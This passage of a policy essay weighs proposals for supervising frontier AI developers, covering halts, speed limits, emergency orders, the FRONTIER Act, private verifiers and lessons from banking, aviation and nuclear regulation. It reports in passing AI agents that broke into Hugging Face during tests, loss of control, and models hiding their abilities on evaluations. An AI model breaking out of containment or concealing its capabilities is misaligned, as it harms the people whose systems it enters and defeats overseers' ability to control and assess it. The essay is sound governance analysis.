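Under ARI's plan, each developer would state in its safety framework the conditions under which it must stop developing or using a model. The government would set minimum standards for these frameworks, covering weapons, hacking, automated research, manipulation, and autonomy (including loss of control). Government examiners would check whether each developer follows its framework and whether the framework is adequate. Private verifiers might later help check compliance, but the government would always judge adequacy itself.

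Perhaps the most consequential detail is ARI's suggestion to halt further development or deployment while officials and a company dispute whether a safeguard is adequate. At present, the company continues during such a dispute. A halt would protect much better against an irreversible mistake, but it would also let a slow or unreasonable official hold up a project worth billions. A deadline for settling disputes would reduce that danger, although it would also let a company win by waiting.

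### Limits on pace

GovAI recommends that governments develop ways to set "a speed limit on capabilities growth". The SAFE AI Act contains a version of this. A speed limit is appealing because it directly addresses how fast AI is improving and doesn't require anyone to show that a particular model is dangerous.

A speed limit on AI improvement requires a measure of capability that companies can't easily manipulate. A developer would want its models to score low, and could arrange this by testing them with poor tools or too little time to think. A developer also may not know how much a training run will improve a model until the run is under way. Officials could instead limit what goes into the research, such as computing power or the number of agents working without direction. These are easier to count, but a better algorithm could still produce a large jump in capability while the inputs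 stayed within the limit.

Rosenbacke and colleagues make a slightly different proposal, in which each developer would state in advance what it must finish checking before it takes the next consequential step. Progress could then be as fast as the checking allowed. How much this would slow a developer depends on which step has to wait. Suppose a developer builds a model in three months and an outsider takes four months to check it. If the next training run had to wait for the check, a new model would appear every seven months. If training could continue and only the use of the new model had to wait until the previous one had been checked, a new model would come into use every four months.

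This rule gives developers good reason to make their models easier to check and to share information promptly, but an understaffed supervisor could accidentally slow the whole industry. If only one developer adopted the rule, its rivals could overtake it, so Rosenbacke and colleagues would make it binding only through a contract that several companies sign.

*How to govern self-improving AI* (Ginns, Preston and Murray, 2026) describes a stricter proposal from the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, in which a person would have to sign off before any successor model was created or promoted. An external review panel would report to a government body, bypassing the company's board if necessary, and only a person from the panel could lift a freeze on the research.

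Sign-off is useful because it comes before a flaw in one model can affect the design of the next. But it again raises the question of what counts as a new model. Developers often build one by adjusting or combining existing models, and a company could make a hundred small adjustments, none of which seemed to need approval. It would help to apply the rule Ball and Ramakrishnan propose for disclosure, which attaches the duty to any decision likely to bring a substantial gain in capability or risk, whatever the company calls the result. The person giving approval would also need enough time to review the agents' work. An hour would be too little for work that took agents a month to produce.

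### Emergency orders

Officials may still face a danger that no framework anticipated. According to ARI, the Trump administration already regularly blocks the release of frontier models on criteria it has not specified. One purpose of a statutory emergency power would therefore be to limit what the government already does.

Under ARI's plan, only senior officials in named offices could issue an emergency order, and only after hearing from technical advisers. The order could halt a model's development, internal use or release, or recall a model already in service. It would take effect at once and lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. The order would then stay in force during a quick court review, but would lapse if the court did not rule within a fixed period. To uphold the order, the court would need substantial evidence of severe harm that was present or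 imminent.

The arrangement takes account of the harm that can come from issuing an unjustified order or delaying a justified one. An order would take effect without waiting for a hearing, but one issued on a Monday morning would normally end by Thursday morning unless officials were prepared to defend it before a judge.

The standard of evidence would rule out emergency orders in some of the cases that most worry supporters of supervision. A model that has greatly improved its successor over a weekend has harmed nobody, and officials might have no proof that it is about to. A judge who applied the standard properly would probably lift the order. In such cases, the ordinary conditions in the company's framework matter more than the emergency power, which ARI expects officials to need only rarely.

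ARI's plan would expire after nine years unless Congress renewed it. Each part would be reviewed in the later years, and the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, would examine the regime before it ended. Although nine years is short for an agency, a developer releasing a new model every three months would go through 36 generations in that time. The regulator could tighten its standards and add new kinds of risk, but could not lower the margin of safety or remove a kind of risk written into the law. This prevents companies from gradually weakening the rules. But without an agreed measure of a model's safety, it would be hard to show that a simpler rule preserved the same margin, so some useless requirements might survive until the law expired.

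### The proposals in Congress

The FRONTIER Act grew out of a broader draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), which Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published in June. The 269-page draft would have required audits of the leading developers twice a year and suspended state laws on AI development for three years, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). House Democrats rejected it within hours. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a safety group also complained that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. The frontier provisions then became a separate bill, according to Baeza Garcia's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (2026).

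The FRONTIER Act would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would set minimum requirements for developers' safety frameworks. This goes beyond the state laws, which leave the content of those frameworks to the companies. Large developers would need an annual audit and would send the Under Secretary a summary of the catastrophic risks from the developers' internal use of their models, normally every three months. They could not develop or operate a frontier model without registering, but registration would require only a disclosure statement and a fee, so it is much weaker than a licence.

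The bill's rule on incidents suits autonomous systems better than California's does. A developer would have to report "loss of control" of a model within 72 hours of knowing enough to reasonably believe that an incident had occurred, even if nobody had been hurt. OpenAI's intrusion would probably have qualified, and lawyers could at least have argued that the company knew enough in late May. But the bill's definitions do not explain what loss of control means, so companies might disagree about smaller cases.

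The largest developers, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would also have to hire a licensed private verifier. The verifier could see unredacted records, question staff and examine internal use, and would report to the company and the Under Secretary at the same time, at least every six months. It could lose its licence if models it had verified proved inadequately protected, unless it had warned of the problem. The risk of losing its licence would encourage candour, but the developer would choose the verifier and might look for a lenient one. ARI would start with government examiners because it thinks no healthy market for verifiers exists yet.

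The shortage could delay the duty. The Under Secretary would have 180 days to write the licensing rules, and the largest developers would have a year from the date the first verifier with spare capacity received a licence. Even if a verifier got its licence the day the rules appeared, assessments might not begin for about 18 months, and if nobody qualified, they would not begin at all.

A verifier would judge whether a company's precautions ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a model had expected benefits of $2 trillion and a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe costing $100 trillion. The expected loss is $1 trillion, so the model would pass. This test compares using the model with never using it. It doesn't compare using the model now with waiting until researchers know more, which is often the most important comparison when harm is irreversible.

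The attorney general could ask a court to fine a developer $10,000 a day for failing to register. For breaches of the reporting duties, the attorney general could seek an injunction or fines of up to $1 million a day for each violation. These penalties would punish a company more readily for hiding a danger than for taking a risk it had honestly described. The three proposals that Hashim and colleagues singled out in December are stronger here because each would let the government block dangerous models. But a power to block releases would not cover models that a company uses only internally, unless it were extended to them.

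The FRONTIER Act has six sponsors, three from each party, and went to two House committees on 23 July (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). In August, Suhas Subramanyam, one of the Democratic sponsors, pressed for a September committee vote and for new wording on how developers contain their models, in response to the Hugging Face incident (Kelley, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, 2026). House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the floor by mid-September (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

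Any bill that Congress has not passed when its term ends in early January will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) thinks the midterm elections could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight, but doesn't expect them to end the patchwork of American AI laws.

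## Whether supervision is premature or unnecessary

If Congress has to start again in January, it can also reconsider whether the country needs a supervisor yet, or at all. Some people call a supervisor premature because they think nobody knows enough to regulate frontier AI well, while others call it unnecessary because they think the first three premises are wrong about how AI will behave. The two groups often oppose the same bills but can disagree completely about the technology. Someone might expect an intelligence explosion within a few years and still think officials would only make it more dangerous.

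### Ball's argument from ignorance

In early 2026 Dean Ball held something close to that view. Ball had co-written the proposal for company-based triggers and been the main drafter of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. In February he published *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)* in his newsletter, Hyperdimensional. His scenarios for automated research ranged from noticeably better models every month or two, in the most cautious, to superintelligence within a couple of years of its starting in earnest, in the most dramatic. He thought both were plausible, and complained that the United States relied mostly on faith in the developers.

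He nevertheless opposed imposing safety standards at that time. He didn't believe officials could write standards that improved on what developers already did, and he thought trying would probably make safety worse. He also expected advanced AI to change both what standards could achieve and what people would want from them. He therefore considered trusting the developers "the best option on the table".

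This argument is strongest where the science is unsettled, for example on how to tell whether a model is hiding its abilities. It is weaker for basic precautions, such as running the monitoring software that OpenAI already had but did not use on the tests that led to the Hugging Face break-in. An official who knew about the tests could have asked why the software wasn't running on them, even without knowing more than OpenAI's engineers.

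Ball did not want the trust to be blind. State laws made companies publish safety plans, but nobody checked whether companies followed them. He compared this to a country where Walmart must publish its accounts but auditors don't exist. The public would have the numbers but no reason to believe them. In reality, private accountants check the books against principles that a private body writes under a federal agency's supervision, and investors mostly trust the result.

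Ball estimates that public companies pay an average of less than 0.1% of their revenue in audit fees, based on an OpenAI coding agent's analysis of official data. At that rate, a developer with revenue of $20 billion would pay up to $20 million a year, enough for about 50 specialists at $400,000 each. This is only a rough guide because accountants have had a long time to settle their methods.

Ball wanted private verifiers to do something similar for AI by checking whether developers kept their own promises and reporting to the public and the government. He thought they could hire experts and buy technology more easily than an agency could. He also warned that the fees might keep out new companies, the industry might capture the verifiers, or the checks might become a formality. He disclosed an affiliation with Fathom, a group that campaigns for private verifiers, and a small stake in an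 AI insurance company.

The audit analogy has a weak point. An accountant checks Walmart's books against principles that Walmart didn't write, but Ball's verifier would check a developer against the developer's own plan, so a developer with a lax plan could pass every time.

### Regulatory markets

Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, summarises a more ambitious scheme that avoids this problem. She developed it with Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, and they call it a regulatory market. It works in four steps:

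1. The government decides what outcome it wants. For example, a model must not make it easier for terrorists to build a biological weapon than existing tools already do.
2. It licenses several private regulators, which compete for customers.
3. Each developer must hire one of them. The private regulator works out the technical requirements, tests the developer's models and insists on changes.
4. The government checks whether each private regulator's methods achieve the outcome. A regulator that fails can lose its licence, and with it all its customers.

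The government therefore decides how much risk is acceptable, but does not have to know how to test for it. Hadfield thinks this decision is now wrongly left to companies. She expects competition to attract the money and talent needed to invent the missing tests, including AI tools that check other AI systems.

California has begun to adopt the private alternative to a supervisor. In September 2026 its governor signed one law that creates a framework for "independent verification organizations" and another that sets standards for AI auditors, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026). Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that the Business Software Alliance, a trade association, objected that California was setting up its own regime while national and international standards were still developing.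 The objection that supervision is premature is therefore also being made against the private alternative.

### Who pays the verifier, who oversees it and who can order a stop

LawAI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* points out that under most of these proposals, developers would choose and pay the organisations that certify them. A verifier that asked difficult questions might lose the contract to one that didn't. Constantin (2026), in *AI's biggest rivals converge on AI regulation*, reports that the heads of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all endorsed independent testing in July. Their support makes a law more likely to pass, but it is also what one would expect if they thought the testers would cause them little trouble.

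LawAI's alternative is compulsory liability insurance. An insurer would have good reason to examine a developer closely, because it would lose its own money if it misjudged the developer. But insurers could not cover the worst catastrophes, and they may take a long time to learn how to price the smaller ones. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* notes that the cyberattack insurance market took about 20 years to mature. Even then, insurers had no good way to verify their customers' precautions.

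Donors could pay instead. AVERI, an institute that promotes audits of frontier AI, is partly funded by philanthropy, according to Fortune (2026). Donor funding removes the developer's influence over the budget, but a law that makes audits compulsory can't easily depend on gifts. The common fund that Rosenbacke and colleagues propose for supervisors seems better than any of these options.

Hadfield answers the worry about lenient private regulators with the threat of losing a licence. That works if the government can tell a lenient regulator from a strict one, as it could with self-driving cars by counting accidents, but catastrophes are too rare for this method. Suppose a strict private regulator keeps the yearly chance of a catastrophe at 1%, while a lenient one lets it rise to 2%. After ten years, the strict one has a 90% chance of a clean record and the lenient one has an 82% chance. Officials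 would learn almost nothing from the records, so they would have to judge the regulators' methods, which takes much of the expertise the scheme was supposed to spare them. Hadfield accepts that the scheme's integrity "rests entirely on the capacity of government" to regulate the private regulators.

A verifier also has no obvious way to stop a developer. It can withdraw its certificate, which would hurt a company that needs customers. Hadfield separately proposes a national register of frontier models, with penalties for any business that buys access to an unregistered one. The government could then cut off a model's sales very quickly by suspending its registration. But a model that a developer uses only for its own research has no buyers, so stopping it would require the power to halt its use inside the company.

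### How Ball's view has changed

Ball's position has changed considerably since 2025. That year he proposed voluntary certification that would protect participating developers from lawsuits over their customers' misuse (*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*). By June 2026, in *What Should Be Done*, he was suggesting that the government could license the auditors and require the largest developers to hold certificates. The auditors would also examine how companies govern recursive self-improvement.

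Ball changed position mainly because the government had begun to intervene anyway. According to Ball, the Trump administration had revoked public access to Anthropic's Fable model and restricted OpenAI's GPT-5.6 to a small set of American companies, but could not say what a developer would have to do to satisfy it. In February the alternative to regulation had been trusting the developers, but by June it was letting officials decide without published standards, and Ball preferred clear rules to that.

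In the same essay he called the complaint that verifiers would only check companies against their own plans "a legitimate criticism". He replied that developers are currently best placed to write good plans, and that there isn't much time. He hoped that auditors working inside the companies would learn enough within a few years to write common standards. Fathom's version is stricter from the start. In the Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, a Fathom writer describes verification as a crash test of the product instead of an audit of the company's word.

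Ball has since joined OpenAI as its Head of Strategic Futures. He told Berruezo (2026), in *Dean Ball (OpenAI)*, that he had signed the open letter "Pacing the Frontier". He said governments should make it a serious priority to work out how they could slow AI development if they wanted to, but warned that a badly designed power to slow it could become a "hugely tyrannical power grab". In *Introducing Intelligence Age* (2026), which he wrote in his own name for OpenAI's website, he says a small class of risks needs collective action, which should be as narrow and modest as possible.

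He still doubts that a government agency should do the checking, but he now accepts that checking might have to be compulsory and wants governments to prepare for a slowdown. He wrote the June essay before he started at OpenAI, and he was reacting to public events. This weakens the case for discounting his new position on the grounds that OpenAI now employs him and has itself backed compulsory audits, as CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports.

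### The Collingridge dilemma

Ball's difficulty is known as the Collingridge dilemma, after the British academic David Collingridge, who described it in 1980. While a technology is new, people can change its course fairly easily, but they don't know enough about its effects to choose a better one. By the time they do, companies have invested heavily, customers depend on the product, and change is slow and expensive.

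Ball worries more about acting early. He told 80,000 Hours in an interview that his big concern was that people would lock themselves into a bad arrangement and so bring about the world they were trying to avoid. Yet his June essay also contains good evidence for the danger of acting late. He warns that restricting who may use frontier models could undermine the case for data centres costing $100 billion each, and that the resulting panic could spread to energy and manufacturing. If he is right, the government has already lost some of its freedom to act, and it loses a little more with each new data centre.

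Wills argues that supervision would let officials learn while they still have leverage, without committing themselves to rules they might regret. They could start by gathering information and spreading good safety practices among developers, and intervene more forcefully only if they found serious risks.

The reply is a good one, but discretion burdens companies even before officials use it. Wills acknowledges that companies may not always know how to comply, and that uncertainty can be expensive. A company may delay a useful product or spend months on precautions that prove unnecessary. According to Ball, developers earn back a significant part of a model's cost in the few months after release, before competitors catch up. If that period lasts four months, an unexpected one-month delay could use up a quarter of it, unless competitors face the same delay.

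The administration's treatment of Fable and GPT-5.6 illustrates the risk of giving officials wide discretion. According to Ball, officials could block a model but had few people who understood frontier AI. The government had hired someone who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic to run its AI testing centre, then dismissed them within days. This doesn't quite test Wills's proposal, which would give officials much better information before they intervened. But a legislature can't guarantee that a future government will keep the experts it hires, so a law that grants wide discretion ought to require officials to publish their reasons and allow a quick appeal.

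### How long it takes to build an agency

Supervisors can only gather knowledge once they are in place, and two recent laws give some idea of how long it might take to get them there. Illinois's governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, and its audits begin on 1 January 2028, about 18 months later, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). California has until 1 January 2029 to set up its register of AI auditors, nearly 28 months after the governor signed the law. Starting audits and setting up a register are both simpler than recruiting experts, clearing them to see secrets and placing them inside companies.

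Suppose Congress passes a law on 1 July 2027. The table compares the date a supervisor would be ready with three possible dates for the automation of AI research. The AI Futures Project thinks AI will probably be able to replace the best human researchers during 2027. OpenAI's target for a fully autonomous AI researcher is March 2028, according to Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*. The third, 2040, is an invented late date.

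| Time to build | Ready in | Automation at the end of 2027 | Automation in March 2028 | Automation at the start of 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months (a small team) | January 2028 | Just in time | 2 months early | 12 years early |
| 18 months (as in Illinois) | January 2029 | 12 months late | 10 months late | 11 years early |
| 28 months (as in California) | November 2029 | 22 months late | 20 months late | 10 years early |

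If the late date is right, Congress could spend another three years learning, pass the law in July 2030, take 28 months to build the agency, and still have it ready seven years early. If either early date is right, a full agency can no longer be ready by the start, and waiting another three years would make it almost five years late.

An agency that started late could still be useful. If the feedback loop faded, or progress only doubled in speed, officials who arrived a year into the acceleration would still have plenty to do. But they would be learning the job while the systems changed quickly, which is roughly what people who call supervision premature want to avoid.

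Early dates also help Ball's case in one respect, because a government short of time might do better to strengthen the position of the assessors already working inside developers than to wait for a new agency. The six-month row is based on a similar assumption.

### AI as a normal technology

The most developed argument that supervision is unnecessary comes from Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. By "normal" they mean that AI belongs in the same class as electricity and the internet, which changed the world over decades and stayed under human control.

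They argue first that AI will spread slowly. Inventing a method, turning it into a useful product and getting people to change how they work are separate steps, and the last is usually the slowest. Factory owners took decades to get the full benefit of electric motors because they had to redesign their buildings and the work done in them. Hospitals and banks, where mistakes have serious consequences, will be slower still. People would therefore have time to notice problems and respond.

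Narayanan and Kapoor also think people can control AI by ordinary means, even if no one ever manages to give it the right values. A company can limit what a system has access to, monitor what it does, require approval for some actions and build in automatic cut-offs, as engineers do with other dangerous machinery. They expect a growing share of human work to consist of this kind of control.

They favour policies that build resilience over policies that restrict access to models. They argue that restricting powerful models to a few companies is hard to enforce, concentrates power, and makes everyone depend on those companies never failing. They would put more effort into defences that work no matter who has the model, such as fixing insecure software.

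Kapoor's more recent work is consistent with this view. He co-authored the July 2026 study in which agents handled the engineering of two AI research projects but showed poor judgment. If good judgment is hard to automate, the feedback loop should run more slowly, although METR's evidence from Anthropic suggests that progress can speed up a good deal even without automating judgment.

The claim that AI will spread slowly is persuasive for the economy as a whole, but much less so for AI developers. A company that uses its own model to build the next one doesn't have to wait for a hospital to change its procedures. It has the experts, the computers and a strong motive, and it can start before anyone outside has heard of the model. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that research has its own bottlenecks, such as slow experiments. That may be true, but the history of electric factories is little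 evidence either way.

The incidents of 2026 give their second claim some support. Proper isolation and monitoring, both ordinary measures, would probably have stopped the agents that broke into Hugging Face. The company could have used these measures but didn't. This is a familiar problem with normal technologies, and governments have often responded by appointing supervisors. Aircraft and nuclear reactors are normal technologies in this sense, and government inspectors still check the airlines and power companies that operate them.

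So the essay is a better argument against licensing or a halt to development than against supervision. It would defeat the case for supervision if it showed that developers will reliably control their own systems, but it doesn't. Resilience is worth having anyway, but it depends on some warning of what to defend against, and the people most likely to have that warning work for the developers.

### Hadfield's reply

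Hadfield rejects the comparison with normal technology for a different reason. She argues that transformative AI will disrupt the legal methods meant to govern it, so governments can't rely on those methods to deal with problems as they arise.

One difficulty is that governments know too little about the models they would supervise. A regulator can test a car's safety by buying one and crashing it, and engineers outside the company understand the physics. Nobody has a comparable science for predicting what a large model will do. Developers keep their best models and methods secret, and few academic laboratories could afford to reproduce them. Experts disagree about whether the danger is extreme or imaginary, and officials have no independent way to judge who is right.

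Agents pose another difficulty. Hadfield discusses a test that the AI executive Mustafa Suleyman proposed, in which someone gives an agent $100,000 and tells it to make $1 million by selling things online. The agent might sign contracts with suppliers, hire people and set prices. If a supplier then wanted to sue, it would need to know whom to sue and where to send the papers. Companies have to register a name and address for this purpose, but agents don't. The user who started the agent may be responsible, but the supplier may have no way to identify them.

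This argument is a strong reply to anyone who thinks existing law will adapt, since contract and liability law can't work when nobody can identify the party involved. But Hadfield writes that these disruptions will follow "if AI develops in the way those building it and funding it expect", and that expectation is much of what Narayanan and Kapoor dispute.

Hadfield's reply also supports less than a full supervisor. She proposes a register of agents, so that each has a traceable owner, and a register of frontier models. Developers would tell the government in confidence how large a model is, what data they trained it on, how they tested it and what risks they know of, but they wouldn't have to meet any safety standard. She says the model register could be a "seed crystal" for later agencies, if the evidence shows that the country needs them. It is therefore also an answer to the charge that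 supervision is premature, and a cheaper one than Wills's, but officials would depend on what developers chose to tell them.

### Forecasts of different things

How much this matters depends on when powerful AI arrives, and forecasters disagree by decades. The AI Futures Project's November 2026 update reported that its authors all thought AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless governments or companies deliberately slowed down. In June, the Forecasting Research Institute published median forecasts of 2050 from experts and 2047 from "superforecasters", people with a good record of prediction.

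The two groups were answering different questions. The Institute asked when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in *every* mainly non-physical occupation, assuming it happens this century. That includes lawyers, managers and teachers as well as AI researchers. A forecaster who answers 2050 must expect AI to reach that level in AI research by 2050 at the latest, and might expect it in 2030. The survey therefore gives only an upper limit on when forecasters expect automated research.

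The wording explains only part of the gap. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. That milestone is about as broad as the Institute's and somewhat harder, yet the two groups' forecasts differ by around two decades. The Institute polled its panel in April and May, before METR's findings about Anthropic, so some panelists may have changed their minds since.

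The forecasts of early automation have also shifted. In February, someone from the AI Futures Project commented under Ball's essay that full automation of AI research was "probably still some years away", though it might come within the year. Nine months later, the group's central forecast was 2027. The change could be a sensible response to new evidence, but anyone planning an agency around 2027 should allow for the date to move again.

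### Policies for early and late dates

Some policies make sense only if one knows when automated research will arrive. If it didn't arrive until 2040, a detailed licensing system that Congress wrote in 2027 would probably regulate the wrong things for years, and waiting for a private market in verification to mature would be reasonable. Waiting would be of little use if automated research arrived in 2028.

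IFP, a think tank, identified 23 measures that would cost little or bring clear benefits even if automated research and its risks never materialised. They include giving the government more information about automated research, making sure companies can build data centres in America, and using the US dialogue with China to prepare ways of verifying a future agreement. Jack Clark, in his newsletter Import AI (2026), compares such measures to fitting a car with pedals and sensors so that the driver can slow down or turn in an emergency.

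Regular reports on internal use belong in this group. If AI is about to take over most research, they might give officials their only early warning. If it isn't, the reports will show that and provide a good reason to leave developers alone. A small team of government experts with a right of access also belongs here. It could be ready within months and would cost very little by the industry's standards, and Narayanan and Kapoor themselves favour more technical expertise in government. Better defences also help whatever the timeline. Ball suggests patching critical software, screening orders for synthetic DNA and watching more closely for disease outbreaks.

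Lorica thinks an AI catastrophe is unlikely and would normally rely on existing law. But he finds one further proposal practical in principle: requiring developers to evaluate an internal model before they use it to build its successor. He is unsure who would set the criteria and decide whether a model had passed. If the requirement took effect early, developers would have to do most of this themselves, with officials watching. A later date would leave time to develop criteria that outsiders could apply.

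A stop authority is the hardest power to fit into this group. If automated research arrives in 2028, Congress would probably have to pass the law before anyone could show that it was needed. But if automated research doesn't arrive until 2040, governments would hold the power for more than a decade with little legitimate use for it, and could be tempted to find other uses. A three-year sunset clause would solve much of this problem, because Congress could review at each renewal whether the reports from inside the companies still justified the power.

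## Whether supervisors could do the job

The value of a power to stop a developer depends on the officials who hold it. Nobody has yet supervised a frontier developer, so there is no direct evidence on how well officials would do. But governments have supervised banks, aircraft makers and nuclear plants for decades, and researchers and official investigators have studied the results in some detail.

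### What closer attention does to banks

Simple comparisons can make supervision look harmful, because examiners spend more time on banks that are large, complicated or already in trouble. Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser (2016) found a way round this in *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance*, published in its final form in the *Journal of Finance* in 2020. The Federal Reserve supervises banks' parent companies through twelve districts, whose boundaries have little to do with where the big banks are now. At the end of 2014, the largest bank in the New York district had assets of $2.6 trillion, while the largest in the St Louis district had $26 billion. A bank with $20 billion would have ranked near the top in St Louis and much lower in New York.

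Examiners' time records from 2006 to 2014 show that roughly the five largest banks in each district got more than twice as many supervisory hours as their size, complexity and condition would predict. Hirtle and colleagues compared these banks with similar ones that ranked lower in other districts. The closely supervised banks had bad-loan ratios about 15–25% lower and less volatile earnings. They were about as profitable as the others and didn't grow significantly more slowly. Hirtle and colleagues estimate that 20% more supervisory hours went with 9–10% less volatility in earnings.

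This is encouraging, and Liberty Street Economics, the New York Fed's blog, reports that studies using other methods also find steadier income at banks that get more supervision. However, Hirtle and colleagues cite some older studies that found slower lending where examiners were tougher. The very largest banks, probably the ones most like a frontier developer, also drop out of their comparison because they have no close match. The study compares more supervision with less, so it can't show what a first supervisor would achieve, and it doesn't identify what the examiners did that helped. Hirtle and colleagues suggest that supervision may give a bank's own risk managers more influence, which would be useful at an AI company too.

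Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues studied whether it matters who the supervisor is in *Inconsistent Regulators* (2013). Under a 1994 law, federal and state examiners take turns at many state-chartered banks, usually switching every 12 or 18 months. Because the turns follow a set schedule, neither group should systematically examine banks in worse condition. Both apply the same rules and rate each bank from 1 (best) to 5 (worst).

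Federal examiners nevertheless made 62% of the downgrades and state examiners 38%. State examiners also made more of the upgrades, which partly cancelled the federal downgrades. The gap was widest in ratings of a bank's management, where examiners have the most room for judgment.

The leniency seems to have had consequences, since more banks failed where state examiners were more lenient than federal ones. Agarwal and colleagues found no evidence that examiners went easy on banks in the hope of getting jobs there. State examiners were more lenient where local unemployment was high and where their agency lacked money or skilled staff. American Banker's *Are State Regulators Too Lax?* notes that the study covered only banks with less than $10 billion in assets, so the pattern may be different at large ones.

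### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank served technology start-ups, and its assets grew from $71 billion to $211 billion between 2019 and 2021. It put much of its customers' money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose in 2022. On 9 March 2023 customers withdrew more than $40 billion. The bank expected another $100 billion in withdrawals the next day, and California closed it. *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023), a report by the Federal Reserve's inspector general, estimates that the failure cost the federal deposit insurance fund about $16.1 billion.

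The Federal Reserve (2023) published a very critical review of its own supervision seven weeks later. Its supervisors had issued 54 formal findings about the bank since 2019, and 31 were still open when it failed, about three times as many as at similar banks. They noted weaknesses in how the bank managed interest rate risk in 2020, 2021 and 2022, but issued no formal finding about them until November 2022. According to the Federal Reserve's *Executive Summary*, they also spent more than seven months preparing an enforcement agreement on the bank's wider management failings, and the bank collapsed before they delivered it.

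Supervisors were slow to act partly because they sought consensus and kept collecting evidence. The Federal Reserve's *Key Takeaways* also attributes the delay to a policy change that put a greater burden of proof on supervisors and made some of them reluctant to escalate. The supervisory team had also not kept up with the bank's growth. It had about eight people until early 2021, when a new team of 20 took over and needed considerable time to make its first assessments. The bank's earlier good ratings added to the delay, because staff wondered whether they could reasonably downgrade it so soon afterwards.

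Access to AI developers does little good unless something forces supervisors to make a decision. A developer that releases a model every three months would have released two while the Fed was drafting its agreement. A law could suspend an activity if a serious finding about it were still open after, say, 30 days. But even a fixed rule depends on officials who will apply it. The bank repeatedly failed its own test of whether it had enough ready cash for a crisis. That broke a regulation, and the supervisors should have demanded immediate action, but they accepted that the problem was merely "operational".

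### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed within five months in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Investigators found that MCAS, flight control software that could automatically push the plane's nose down, contributed to both crashes.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approved the design of Boeing's 737 MAX in 2017, but Boeing employees had done most of the checking. The FAA can authorise a manufacturer's staff to act on its behalf. By 2016 it had delegated 87% of the certification work on the MAX to Boeing, according to Fierce Electronics' *Federal audit of Boeing 737 Max certification questions lack of FAA oversight*.

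The Department of Transportation's inspector general found that the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. It also found that engineers in the FAA's Boeing office had trouble balancing certification work with oversight, and that the system did not ensure that the delegated staff were independent enough. In a simulator, a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly, a condition the pilot called "catastrophic". Federal guidelines assume a response within four seconds. Boeing withheld the test result from the FAA. In February 2021, nearly two years after the second crash, the inspector general concluded that the FAA still had much work to do on its certification process, as Gates (2021) reported in *Watchdog highlights ‘weaknesses’ in FAA oversight, urges further reform*.

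The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *Final Committee Report*, which the committee's Democratic staff wrote, described the FAA's failure as regulatory capture. FAA officials gave the committee examples of managers who had overruled the agency's technical experts at Boeing's request. Criticism came from both parties. The Senate Commerce Committee, under a Republican chairman, found that Boeing had inappropriately influenced simulator tests while the FAA was deciding whether the aircraft could fly again.

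Delegation also has serious defenders. An expert committee appointed by the transportation secretary warned that radical changes could jeopardise aviation's high level of safety, according to FreightWaves' *Experts’ review defends FAA certification process that approved 737 MAX*. In July 2026, after a long suspension, the FAA again allowed Boeing to issue airworthiness certificates for all its new 737 MAX and 787 aircraft. These certificates confirm that each aircraft is fit to fly, and issuing them is a narrower job than approving a design.

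So a regulator can reasonably leave many tests to the company, but it needs enough experts of its own to know which tests matter and to repeat some of them. AI developers already do much of the testing of their own models, and a supervisor who relied on their summaries would be in much the same position as the FAA was. A supervisor ought to be able to find something like the simulator result, which was in Boeing's records and might have come up in a conversation with the test pilot.

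### Nuclear power

Critics of American nuclear regulation accept that it made reactors safe, but say it also made them too expensive to build. The worst accident at an American power reactor, at Three Mile Island in 1979, melted part of the core but released little radiation, and most studies have found no clear effect on the health of people nearby. Meanwhile, construction almost stopped. The two newest reactors, at Vogtle in Georgia, started commercial service in 2023 and 2024, about seven years late. They cost more than $30 billion, over twice the original estimate.

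The critics explain this partly by incentives. Congress set up the NRC in the 1970s to regulate nuclear power without promoting it. The public blames such an agency for an accident but not for a plant that nobody built, even if a coal plant runs instead and its pollution kills people. Congress responded in 2024 with the ADVANCE Act, which told the NRC to avoid unnecessarily limiting the use of nuclear power.

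Regulation is only part of the explanation. Utilities had begun cancelling reactors before Three Mile Island, as demand for electricity grew more slowly and borrowing became expensive. At Vogtle, the builders started with an incomplete design and their main contractor went bankrupt. France, which also had safety regulators, brought more than 50 reactors into service in about two decades.

The criticism also applies much more to licensing and construction rules than to the resident inspectors. American reactors produced less than 60% of their potential output around 1980 and have produced about 90% since the early 2000s, with inspectors on site throughout. The inspectors evidently didn't prevent this improvement, though the figures don't show that they caused it.

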